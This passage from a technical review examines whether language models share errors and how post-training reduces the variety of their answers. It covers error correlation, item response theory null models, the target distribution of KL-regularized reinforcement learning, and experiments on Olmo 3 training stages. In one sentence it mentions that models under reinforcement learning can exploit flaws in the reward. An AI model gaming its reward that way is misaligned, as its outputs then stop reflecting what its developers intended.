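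The models may have seen some of the answers in training, because the events had already happened. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions that all three models answered correctly and with extreme confidence. Removing them raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter would miss any question whose answer only one or two of the models had seen.

A larger problem is that the outcome is part of every model's error. When an event happens, all forecasts below 1 are too low, and when it doesn't, all forecasts above 0 are too high. If forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcome $o$, and each has variance $s^2$, their errors still have a correlation of

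$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(o)}{\mathrm{Var}(o)+s^2}.$$

Suppose that 40% of events happen and that two forecasters make independent guesses that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors correlate at $0.24/(0.24+0.04)$, or 0.86, higher than any of Spiro's figures. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research. That comparison is fair only if the human figures include the outcome in the same way. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove the effect of the shared outcome.

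Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar weakness. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions and subtracted the same human rating from every model's score. If that rating was unusual, all the models appear to make the same error.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open before and after the release of ChatGPT, the human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro adjusted for that, the remaining movement towards the models' forecasts was too small to distinguish from zero, though the test would have missed a small effect.

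### Difficulty as part of chance

In the table of four pairs, the models in the bottom row have a positive error consistency only because the same questions are hard for both. The chance formula is based on all questions being equally difficult, so it gives an expected agreement of 68%, while two otherwise unrelated models would actually agree on 76% of the questions.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Nathanael Jo, Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan tested how much this matters for the two studies of multiple-choice questions. Garg is also an author of Kim and colleagues' paper. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly is

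$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1)=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $a_i$ is how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability using the normal distribution. The parameter $d_i$ stands for difficulty, though higher values mean easier items. With $a_i=1$, a model of ability 0.84 has an 80% chance on an item with $d_i=0$, a 97% chance if $d_i=1$ and a 44% chance if $d_i=-1$.

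After fitting these values, Jo and colleagues subtract the predicted probability of a correct answer from each actual result, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They then correlate these differences between models. The correlation is positive if two models succeed and fail on the same items more often than expected from their abilities and the items' difficulties.

The HELM and Hugging Face data were compared with four null models: one from Kim and colleagues, one from Goel and colleagues, a version of item response theory that gives every item the same difficulty, and the full version, which lets difficulty vary. Language models showed substantial excess correlation relative to each of the first three, which ignore differences in difficulty. Under the full version, the correlations were much weaker, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

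Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty and judged it unimportant. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found about the same CAPA in each group, with a slight rise for the hardest. But models can still choose the same wrong option on questions of equal difficulty. Jo and colleagues' main analysis treats every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that many models choose has its own difficulty, and agreement on it counts as expected. This may explain part of the difference between the two results, but not all of it, because the excess agreement also shrank when Jo and colleagues treated each question as a single item.

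Whether to count agreement on a tempting option as expected depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone who wants a second model to catch the first one's errors cares only how often both are wrong together, and attributing those errors to difficulty doesn't make them less frequent. In the bottom row of the table, when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 40% of the time, twice the rate for unrelated errors on equally hard questions. Difficulty matters more to someone asking whether developers have made their models needlessly alike, because even very different models would struggle with a hard question.

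### How the choice of models changes the result

Item response theory has no outside measure of difficulty, so it rates a question as hard when many models in the panel get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the method will rate the questions in that blind spot as hard and find no excess agreement.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 small statistical models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and tend to make similar errors. When the researchers analysed only the random forests, they measured almost no excess correlation. The correlation among the random forests reappeared when they added two other kinds of model, followed by 25 artificial models that were right or wrong at random, regardless of the question. Similarly, OpenAI's models on HELM seemed unrelated when analysed alone but correlated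 once other companies' models were added.

With a uniform panel, the method rated many questions as extremely easy or extremely hard. More varied models disagreed about those questions, which moved the estimates towards the middle. Jo and colleagues also prove that the guaranteed precision of the fitted values falls as the panel becomes less varied.

Adding models can also cause the opposite error. Every question is equally hard for the artificial models, so adding enough of them would hide real differences in difficulty, and ordinary agreement on hard questions would look like excess agreement. A panel needs models that differ for realistic reasons. Measuring difficulty by how people do on the same test would avoid the circularity, but questions that are hard for people may be easy for models.

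### A null model that explains everything

Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however correlated, there is a null model under which the language models are independent. The proof assigns each language model a probability of success on each question, which is 1 if it answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. Every outcome is then certain, so no correlation remains to explain. Even two language models that always fail together would count as independent, because the null model already gives both a zero chance of success on every question they fail.

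No researcher would choose such an extreme null model, but a less extreme one can have a similar effect. Another theorem shows that as null models become flexible enough to match the data, the average leftover correlation between any two evaluated models shrinks to zero. When the researchers changed their null model to give each evaluated model several kinds of ability instead of one, the leftover correlations on both leaderboards moved towards zero. A finding of no excess agreement therefore means little unless there is a good reason to adjust for everything the null model adjusts for.

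The HELM results could mean that the models are independent once their ability and the difficulty of the questions are accounted for, or that they are so alike that the method counts their shared weaknesses as difficulty. Jo and colleagues tried to decide between these explanations by fitting two kinds of ability, but on HELM both closely followed overall accuracy, which is consistent with either explanation.

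The Hugging Face data were more informative, because the models formed two clusters that did not follow accuracy. Performance by subject did not support specialization as the explanation, such as one cluster being good at mathematics and the other at reading. The clusters matched the models' developers and families more closely. Jo and colleagues conclude that some real monoculture exists among these models, since shared origins are what a measure of monoculture should detect.

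They advise evaluators to choose a varied set of models and questions, and to use theory to decide what kinds of agreement to treat as normal. Evaluators should then repeat the analysis with every null model that seems reasonable. If the results differ, they should look for the cause, as the researchers did with the clusters. By this standard, Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues have shown that models share more errors than accuracy alone predicts, but it remains uncertain how many more they share than question difficulty would explain.

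Models with excess agreement can still disagree often. Two models that are each 80% accurate and agree on 84% of two-option questions have an error consistency of 0.5, but they give different answers to about one question in six. Researchers on algorithmic fairness use the term multiplicity for cases where equally accurate models reach different decisions about the same person. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) looked for both patterns in 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four variations of the prompt. The results fell between the extremes. The models were similar, but it was rare for every model to reject the same person and leave no way to get a different decision. Changing the prompt produced some variety even in a single model's predictions.

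### Predicting shared errors from ordinary writing

Testing every pair of models on every task would be expensive, so predicting shared errors from the models' other outputs would help. Tieman and Markou found that models farther apart in compression distance tend to share fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks (see the section on metrics).

Their measure of shared failure allows for tempting wrong answers. Each model answered every question five times, giving up to 25 pairings for any two models. Among the pairings in which at least one answer was wrong, Tieman and Markou counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer. If the two models' error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the rate expected by chance is

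$$\frac{e_1e_2}{e_1+e_2-e_1e_2}\times h,$$

where $h$ is the average probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, estimated from the other 36 models. For two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with $h=0.5$, the expected rate is 5.6%. The excess is then divided by its largest possible value, as in error consistency.

Holding embedding distance fixed as well as ability strengthened the relation. The average rank correlation was then −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. The corrected rate of shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs closest in compression distance and 0.086 among the most distant. For embedding distance, the same comparison gave 0.141 and 0.139.

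The result also depends on the correction for character frequencies. Without it, models farther apart in compression distance shared slightly more errors (a correlation of 0.101 with ability held fixed). Three versions of the distance formula gave nearly the same result, but Tieman and Markou have not repeated the test with other compressors.

Within-model variety could explain part of the relation between compression distance and shared errors. A model whose answers vary widely from run to run will tend to look distant from every other model. Because its wrong answers also vary, they will rarely match those of other models. Tieman and Markou estimate that differences between individual models, rather than particular pairings, account for 59% of the variation in compression distance and 61% to 85% of the variation in shared failure. They measured each model's variety on the open-ended prompts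 but did not control for it when predicting shared errors. Doing so would help show whether compression distance identifies pairs of models with different weaknesses or mainly identifies models with inconsistent answers.

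## How training narrows a single model

Post-training usually makes a model's answers less varied. Robert Kirk and colleagues published early evidence of this in 2023, finding that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, both among repeated answers to one prompt and across prompts. But the same study found no meaningful difference for instruction following, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

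Researchers have attributed the loss of variety to different training stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, earlier papers traced it to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for reasoning problems, to direct preference optimization (DPO) for stories and to the reward step for creative tasks. Wu and Farnia (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* that base models' continuations vary less than the text they learned from, so some narrowing happens before post-training.

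Reinforcement learning is the easiest stage to analyse, because a single formula gives the distribution it aims for.

### The target of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training software samples answers from the model, scores them and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A model that pursues only the score may drift into odd text that exploits flaws in the reward. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi(y)$ is the new model's probability of answer $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's, the divergence is

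$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

To find the best distribution, define

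$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. When we substitute this for the reward in $J$, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the divergence can't be negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Training therefore targets the old probabilities multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to 1. DPO has the same target but doesn't use a separate reward model, so the formula applies to both common forms of preference optimization.

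This result was already well known when GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used it to ask how varied the target is. For any two answers A and B, the constant $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The table gives the probability of A in the target.

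| Rewards | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 60% |
| A higher by 0.1 | 80% | 99.997% |
| B higher by 0.1 | 36% | 0.007% |

If two answers have equal rewards, their odds don't change, however weak the penalty. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^1$, or 2.7, at $\beta=0.1$ and by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at $\beta=0.01$. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the same gap multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{43}$. With $\beta$ this low, the target puts almost all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if the runner-up is nearly as good.

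The two answers end up equally probable only if B's reward exceeds A's by exactly $\beta\log 1.5$, which offsets A's higher starting probability. That gap is 0.041 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.004 at $\beta=0.01$. With a weak penalty, a learned reward would have to be extremely precise to keep both answers in use.

RLHF can turn a small majority among raters into a much larger one in the model's output. It usually assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, so if 55% of raters prefer A, the learned reward gap is about 0.20. If the two answers start out equally probable, the target gives A a probability of 55% at $\beta=1$, which matches the raters, but 88% at $\beta=0.1$ and practically 100% at $\beta=0.01$. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) warn of this effect when developers pool judgments from people who disagree.

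The divergence above is the "reverse" form, which averages over the new model's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that flexible models can match a target with several peaks under either the reverse or the forward form. Narrowing depends instead on whether the target has several peaks, which depends mostly on the rewards, the starting probabilities and $\beta$. A common explanation attributes narrowing to the reverse form, which textbooks call mode-seeking, but that term describes how a simple distribution fitted this way tends to settle on one peak of a complicated one.

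### When all correct answers earn the same reward

With verifiable rewards, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.3 for one correct method, 0.2 for another and 0.5 for wrong answers. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, the target distribution gives the two correct methods 0.6 and 0.4, and wrong answers almost nothing. Total variety falls, but the ratio between the two correct methods stays at 3 to 2.

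GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so they still count many targets of this kind as collapsed. If the starting model uses one correct method a hundred times as often as another, the target keeps that ratio. Their criticism is fair if the purpose of reinforcement learning is to find rare solutions. But the imbalance comes from the starting model, so the formula doesn't explain how training would make correct answers less varied than before.

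In practice, training can still narrow a model's outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for producing either "1" or "2" in the right format. They tried a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, and all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer. Most of those runs settled on "1", which the starting model favoured, but some settled on "2". The target can't explain those exceptions, because it never reverses a preference between equally rewarded answers.

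The training process offers a likely explanation. In the simplest version without a penalty, each step raises an answer's score (the number that softmax turns into a probability) in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. In the example with two correct methods, the average reward is 0.5, so the first method's score rises by 0.15 units and the second's by only 0.10. The more common method pulls further ahead simply because the model samples it more often, and this continues as long as wrong answers remain. Early luck in sampling can also put the less common method in front, after which the same process favours it. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the original balance, but a weak penalty does so only weakly.

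*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure toward lower variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. Some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, use no KL penalty in their RLVR stage, so no fixed balance between rewards and starting probabilities limits how far a small advantage can grow.

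Ordinary training can narrow a model without causing the total collapse seen in the task with two possible answers. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a learned reward. Two standard algorithms reduced the average embedding distance between its answers from 0.220 to about 0.19. The number of functionally distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, but both changes were well within the standard error of about 0.25. A training run stops long before it reaches its theoretical optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

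### Raters who favour familiar text

Equal quality doesn't guarantee equal rewards. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this taste, which they call typicality bias, is a basic cause of within-model collapse. They model the reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

leaving out a noise term. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, and the base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters give higher marks to more typical text of equal usefulness. Putting this reward into the target formula gives

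$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally useful answers, training therefore raises the old probabilities to a power above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole answers. For the pair that starts at 0.6 and 0.4, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the power is 2 and the first answer's share rises to 69%. At $\beta=0.01$, the power is 11 and the share rises to 99%. Without the bias, the first answer's share would have stayed at 60% in both cases.

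To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, and tested whether the more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful. It did, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

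There is good evidence that $\alpha$ is positive, but that alone does not show a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or tone, and a base model may give clear writing a higher probability than muddled writing, so part of $\alpha$ could reflect real usefulness that the correctness rating leaves out. We also cannot insert 0.57 directly into the formula, because it applies to average log-probability per token and to HelpSteer's rating scale, while $\beta$ applies to the reward scale of a particular training run.

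The mathematics is the same whether raters reward typical text out of bias or because it is better. In either case, a model trained on their judgments will concentrate on answers it already favoured. Zhang and colleagues reason that a different kind of prompt should still be able to recover much of the lost variety.

### When imitation narrows a model

SFT involves no reward, and its objective does not itself favor narrow distributions. SFT minimizes the average of $-\log\pi(y)$ over example answers, which is lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability as the source of the examples does. The ideal model's answers to a prompt therefore vary as much as the source's do, and it always gives the same answer only if the source does.

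Skobelev and colleagues tested this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers match. Their collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people it should imitate. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the people, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than theirs.

A fitted model can miss in either direction. Let $p$ be the true distribution, $q$ the distribution that a training run produces, and $b$ the average error over many runs. The expected collision probability is then

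$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i q_i^2=\sum_i p_i^2+\underbrace{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(q_i)}_{\text{random error}}+\sum_i b_i^2+2\sum_i p_i b_i.$$

Random error always makes a model more repetitive on average. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and half of all training runs produce a 60:40 split while the other half produce 40:60. The average across runs is still even, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two people. Systematic error can make a model either more or less repetitive. If people split 90:10 and a partly trained model splits 70:30, two answers from the model match 58% of the time, compared with 82% for two people, so the model is too varied.

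Skobelev and colleagues found ratios both above and below 1. They compared four small instruction-tuned models with human responses to three large social surveys. Three of the four models started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and fine-tuning on enough human responses brought all four close to 1. They also tested a collection of human solutions to programming problems, measuring similarity in program structure instead of exact matches. There the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides. They also prove that the difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

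*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models wrote less varied stories the more closely they fitted the fine-tuning data, and that adding more examples reduced variety further. This is consistent with the seemingly opposite result for models trained on survey responses if the two kinds of fine-tuning data differ in variety, because more training brings a model closer to the variety of its examples. Survey responses come from thousands of people who answered the same questions, while instruction datasets usually cover a narrower range than web text does.

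Springer and colleagues asked models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled eight features of each story, such as its setting, genre and main character's name, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels to measure variety. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the released instruction-tuned versions, larger models wrote less varied ones. A larger model can fit narrow training examples more closely, which may explain this pattern. The comparison doesn't isolate supervised fine-tuning (SFT), however, because the released versions of both families also went through preference optimization.

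### Three training lines from one base model

The public intermediate versions of Olmo 3 allowed Karouzos and colleagues to separate the stages. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base model with 12 descendants in three lines:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. SFT used about 2.3 million examples from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and DPO and RLVR followed.
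- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but the SFT data came from a wider range of sources and contained no reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The six variants differ in which tasks earned rewards and how long training lasted.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, general instructions, stories and questions about contested values. Each model generated 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. The table shows the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

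| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

No single stage accounts for the loss in every model line. The Think models lost most of their variety at SFT, while the Instruct models lost a large part of theirs at DPO. DPO removed fewer points from the Think line (4 of the remaining 38) than from the Instruct line (23 of 62), partly because the Think line had less variety left. But DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about a tenth compared with more than a third.

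Averages also hide large differences between tasks. SFT reduced the Think line's variety by 80% on one set of news summaries but by 45% on instructions with checkable constraints. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered variety by 63 points on predicting a program's output but raised it by 21 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Reinforcement learning then lowered variety on GSM8K by 37 points.

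The raters' preference for familiar text can't directly explain most of these losses. The Think line narrowed mainly during SFT, before any preference judgments were used. The DPO data mostly paired a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's, and the Instruct line also used pairs judged by GPT models. A GPT judge may have inherited the human preference for familiar text, but nobody has measured that here.

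Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at SFT to the data, because two related teachers produce similar answers and a student that copies them becomes just as uniform. The comparison is complicated because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already finished SFT, rather than from the base model. The Instruct figure of −38 is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first removed 62 points and the second restored 24.

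So the table doesn't show the effect of Instruct's data on a fresh base model, which could be larger or smaller than 38 points. The restored variety supports Skobelev and colleagues' argument that SFT can widen a narrow model as well as narrow a varied one. It is weaker evidence for the advice to use more teachers, because the Instruct data also differed in format and subject matter. A clean test would train copies of the same base model on two equally large datasets, one from two teachers and one from ten.

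The same problem affects the DPO comparison. The two lines began DPO with different amounts of variety and used partly different preference pairs, so either difference could explain why one lost 4 points and the other 23. Karouzos and colleagues favour the difference in starting variety. They add that DPO's reverse KL penalty makes it mode-seeking, an intuition that GX-Chen and colleagues reject.

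RL-Zero's 93% is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models also learned less, and a model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56% of problems correctly on the first try, the RL-Zero variants 50% to 61%, and the finished Think model 93%. On stories, a language model judge preferred RL-Zero's version to the base model's only about half the time.

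The variant trained longer on code is an exception. It learned to solve about two-thirds of the problems in the programming test HumanEval. The distance among all its programs was slightly higher than the base model's (0.439 versus 0.411), but the distance among its correct programs was lower (0.071 versus 0.123). The base model solved far fewer problems, so the two figures for correct programs cover different problems. Even so, the result suggests that reinforcement learning narrows the range of correct answers when it teaches a model a lot.

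### Whether written reasoning causes the narrowing

A Think model might give similar answers because it reasons its way to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made Think models skip their reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block. They report that this restored no variety on any task and conclude that the narrowing lies in the models' weights.

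On most tasks, including GSM8K, the figures support them. Summaries are a clear exception, as the average distances in their appendix show.

| Summaries of | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

On Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning recovered more than four-fifths of the lost distance, but it also made the summaries worse. The share of the Think model's summaries that a language model judge preferred to human-written references fell from 38% to 13% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from poor summaries, since a summary can go wrong in many ways. The experiment shows that skipping the reasoning is not a general remedy, but it does not show that reasoning never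 narrows the answers.

### Removed errors and real narrowing

The section on metrics described how Karouzos and colleagues separate removed errors from real narrowing: they measure the distance among all answers, $D_a$, and among only the correct ones, $D_c$. They did this for six tasks with checkable answers. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{trained}}},$$

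and the rest comes from the disappearance of errors. The table compares the base model with the finished Think model.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Think, all | Think, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 |

On GSM8K, the distance fell by 0.121 among all answers and by 0.085 among correct ones, so about 70% of the loss is real narrowing. The same calculation gives 65% for the short programs and 95% for the instructions. Karouzos and colleagues report lower shares of 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for the short programs and 83% for the instructions. They report a share below 10% for HumanEval.

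The exact shares are therefore uncertain. One reason is that $D_c$ is defined only for problems with at least two correct answers, so the base model's average covers fewer problems, and probably easier ones, than the trained model's. Comparing the models only on problems both can solve would avoid this, and the published shares may come from such a comparison. By either set of figures, correct answers became more alike on all three tasks in the table, and removed errors account for nearly all of the loss of variety on HumanEval.

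Developers often improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most common one, but narrowing reduces this gain because it depends on variety. On a set of algebra problems, the Think model without reasoning and an RL-Zero model each answered about 49% correctly on the first try. RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as far apart, and voting among 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Voting also lowers accuracy when a model's most common answer is wrong, as happened with most of the models on questions designed to trigger common misconceptions.

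For stories and questions about values, no automatic check can tell errors from good alternatives. The finished Think model's stories were much less varied than the base model's, but the judge preferred them 97% of the time. On contested values, the Think model kept only 22% of the base model's variety. This loss may mean the model has stopped offering some points of view, although a user might still get them by asking.

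### A narrow default and lost steerability

In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues distinguished default collapse from in-context steerability. A model shows default collapse when it concentrates on one perspective in response to neutral prompts. In-context steerability is its ability to adopt another perspective faithfully when prompted to. For example, an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default causes little trouble if it switches to vegan recipes once it learns that the user is vegan. Nearly all the evidence on within-model collapse comes from repeatedly sampling responses to a neutral prompt, which measures default collapse but not steerability.

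To test whether training damages both, the researchers used CDEval, a set of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. The test questions included two areas of life, work and family, that the training questions never covered. A question counted as steerable only if the model took each side when instructed to.

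Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral test questions well before they had seen every training example once. Steerability declined as training continued, until models often chose the trained side even when prompted to choose the other. In RLHF and DPO, steerability fell more when the KL penalty was weaker. When models answered in their own words, the decline came later, and some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

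"Default collapse" in this experiment differs slightly from within-model collapse, because Dierking and colleagues record only which option has the higher probability on each question. A model that gives the individualist option a probability of 0.6 every time would count as fully collapsed, although two of its answers to the same question would differ 48% of the time. The training was also made one-sided to isolate the effect, whereas commercial training combines many aims. The experiment shows that post-training can damage steerability, but it does not measure how much it has done so in commercial models.

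A model may fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested perspective, or because it identifies the right answer but doesn't give it. To distinguish the two, the researchers asked models which option expressed a given value. In most cases where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the right option. But the recognition test offered the same two options as the training questions, so wrong answers could come from a strong tendency to pick the trained option rather than from lost knowledge of what collectivism is. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly in place, so developers may be able to give a model a narrow default without making the alternatives unavailable.

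## How separately trained models come to agree

Training can make two models more repetitive without making them agree. The effect on agreement depends on whether the models already had the same most likely answer. Suppose two models each choose among three answers, and training sharpens both by raising every probability to the fifth power and rescaling, much as preference optimization can (see the previous section). The table gives the chance that an answer drawn from one model matches an answer drawn from the other.

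| Favourites | Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Match before | Match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.92, 0.07, 0.01) and (0.92, 0.01, 0.07) | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Different | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (0.75, 0.25, 0.00) and (0.25, 0.75, 0.00) | 0.41 | 0.37 |

At the twentieth power, the models with the same favourite would match almost every time, and those with different favourites about 2% of the time.

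Most of the rise from 0.37 to 0.85 comes from each model repeating itself more often. Dividing each match rate by the models' chance of matching themselves removes that effect. The resulting ratio rises from 0.97 to nearly 1 for the models with the same favourite, which were almost identical to begin with. It falls from 0.98 to 0.59 for the models with different favourites, because sharpening turns a slight difference in preference into a large one.

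Training on the same reward can give two models the same favourite answer, which sharpening alone can't do. Suppose the models with different favourites both train on a reward that scores answer A 0.1 higher than the other answers. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, A becomes the favourite of both, and their match rate rises from 0.41 to 0.54. With $\beta=0.01$, they match almost every time.

When separately trained models favour the same answers, the cause must therefore be something the models have in common. The main candidates are overlapping pretraining text, similar fine-tuning and preference data, training on other models' answers, and the answers being correct or conventional.

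### Favourites in base models

If pretraining makes separately trained models agree, base models should already favour the same answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this with metaphors. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them the opening of a helpful reply ("Sure! Happy to help.") and the start of a metaphor, then had them complete the metaphor 100 times for each of five topics. The table shows each model's most common comparison.

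| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

The three models agreed on doubt and language, gave related images for hope, and disagreed on time. Yet finished models overwhelmingly compare time to a river, as the section on open-ended prompts showed. The sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from Olmo 3 7B also use a river after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Pretraining seems to have supplied both clichés, and something later seems to have made the river more common.

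The prompt also affects how varied the completions are. When three stock metaphors came before the unfinished one, 82% of the completions about time compared it to a river and 17% to a thief. After three coherent but less familiar metaphors, only 27% used the river and 2% the thief, and the rest were spread over 26 other comparisons. A base model that continues a list of clichés with another cliché is predicting the text well, so its narrowness there is not a defect. The narrowness becomes a defect if post-training makes the model respond to every request as if it called for a cliché.

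Parikh ran a broader test on 96 categories of one-word answers. For each category, he took the six or so most popular answers among his 105 finished models and looked up the probability that several base models gave to each. The base models ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected from a random ranking. The test covers only answers that were popular among the finished models, so it can't show how much probability a base model gives to other answers.

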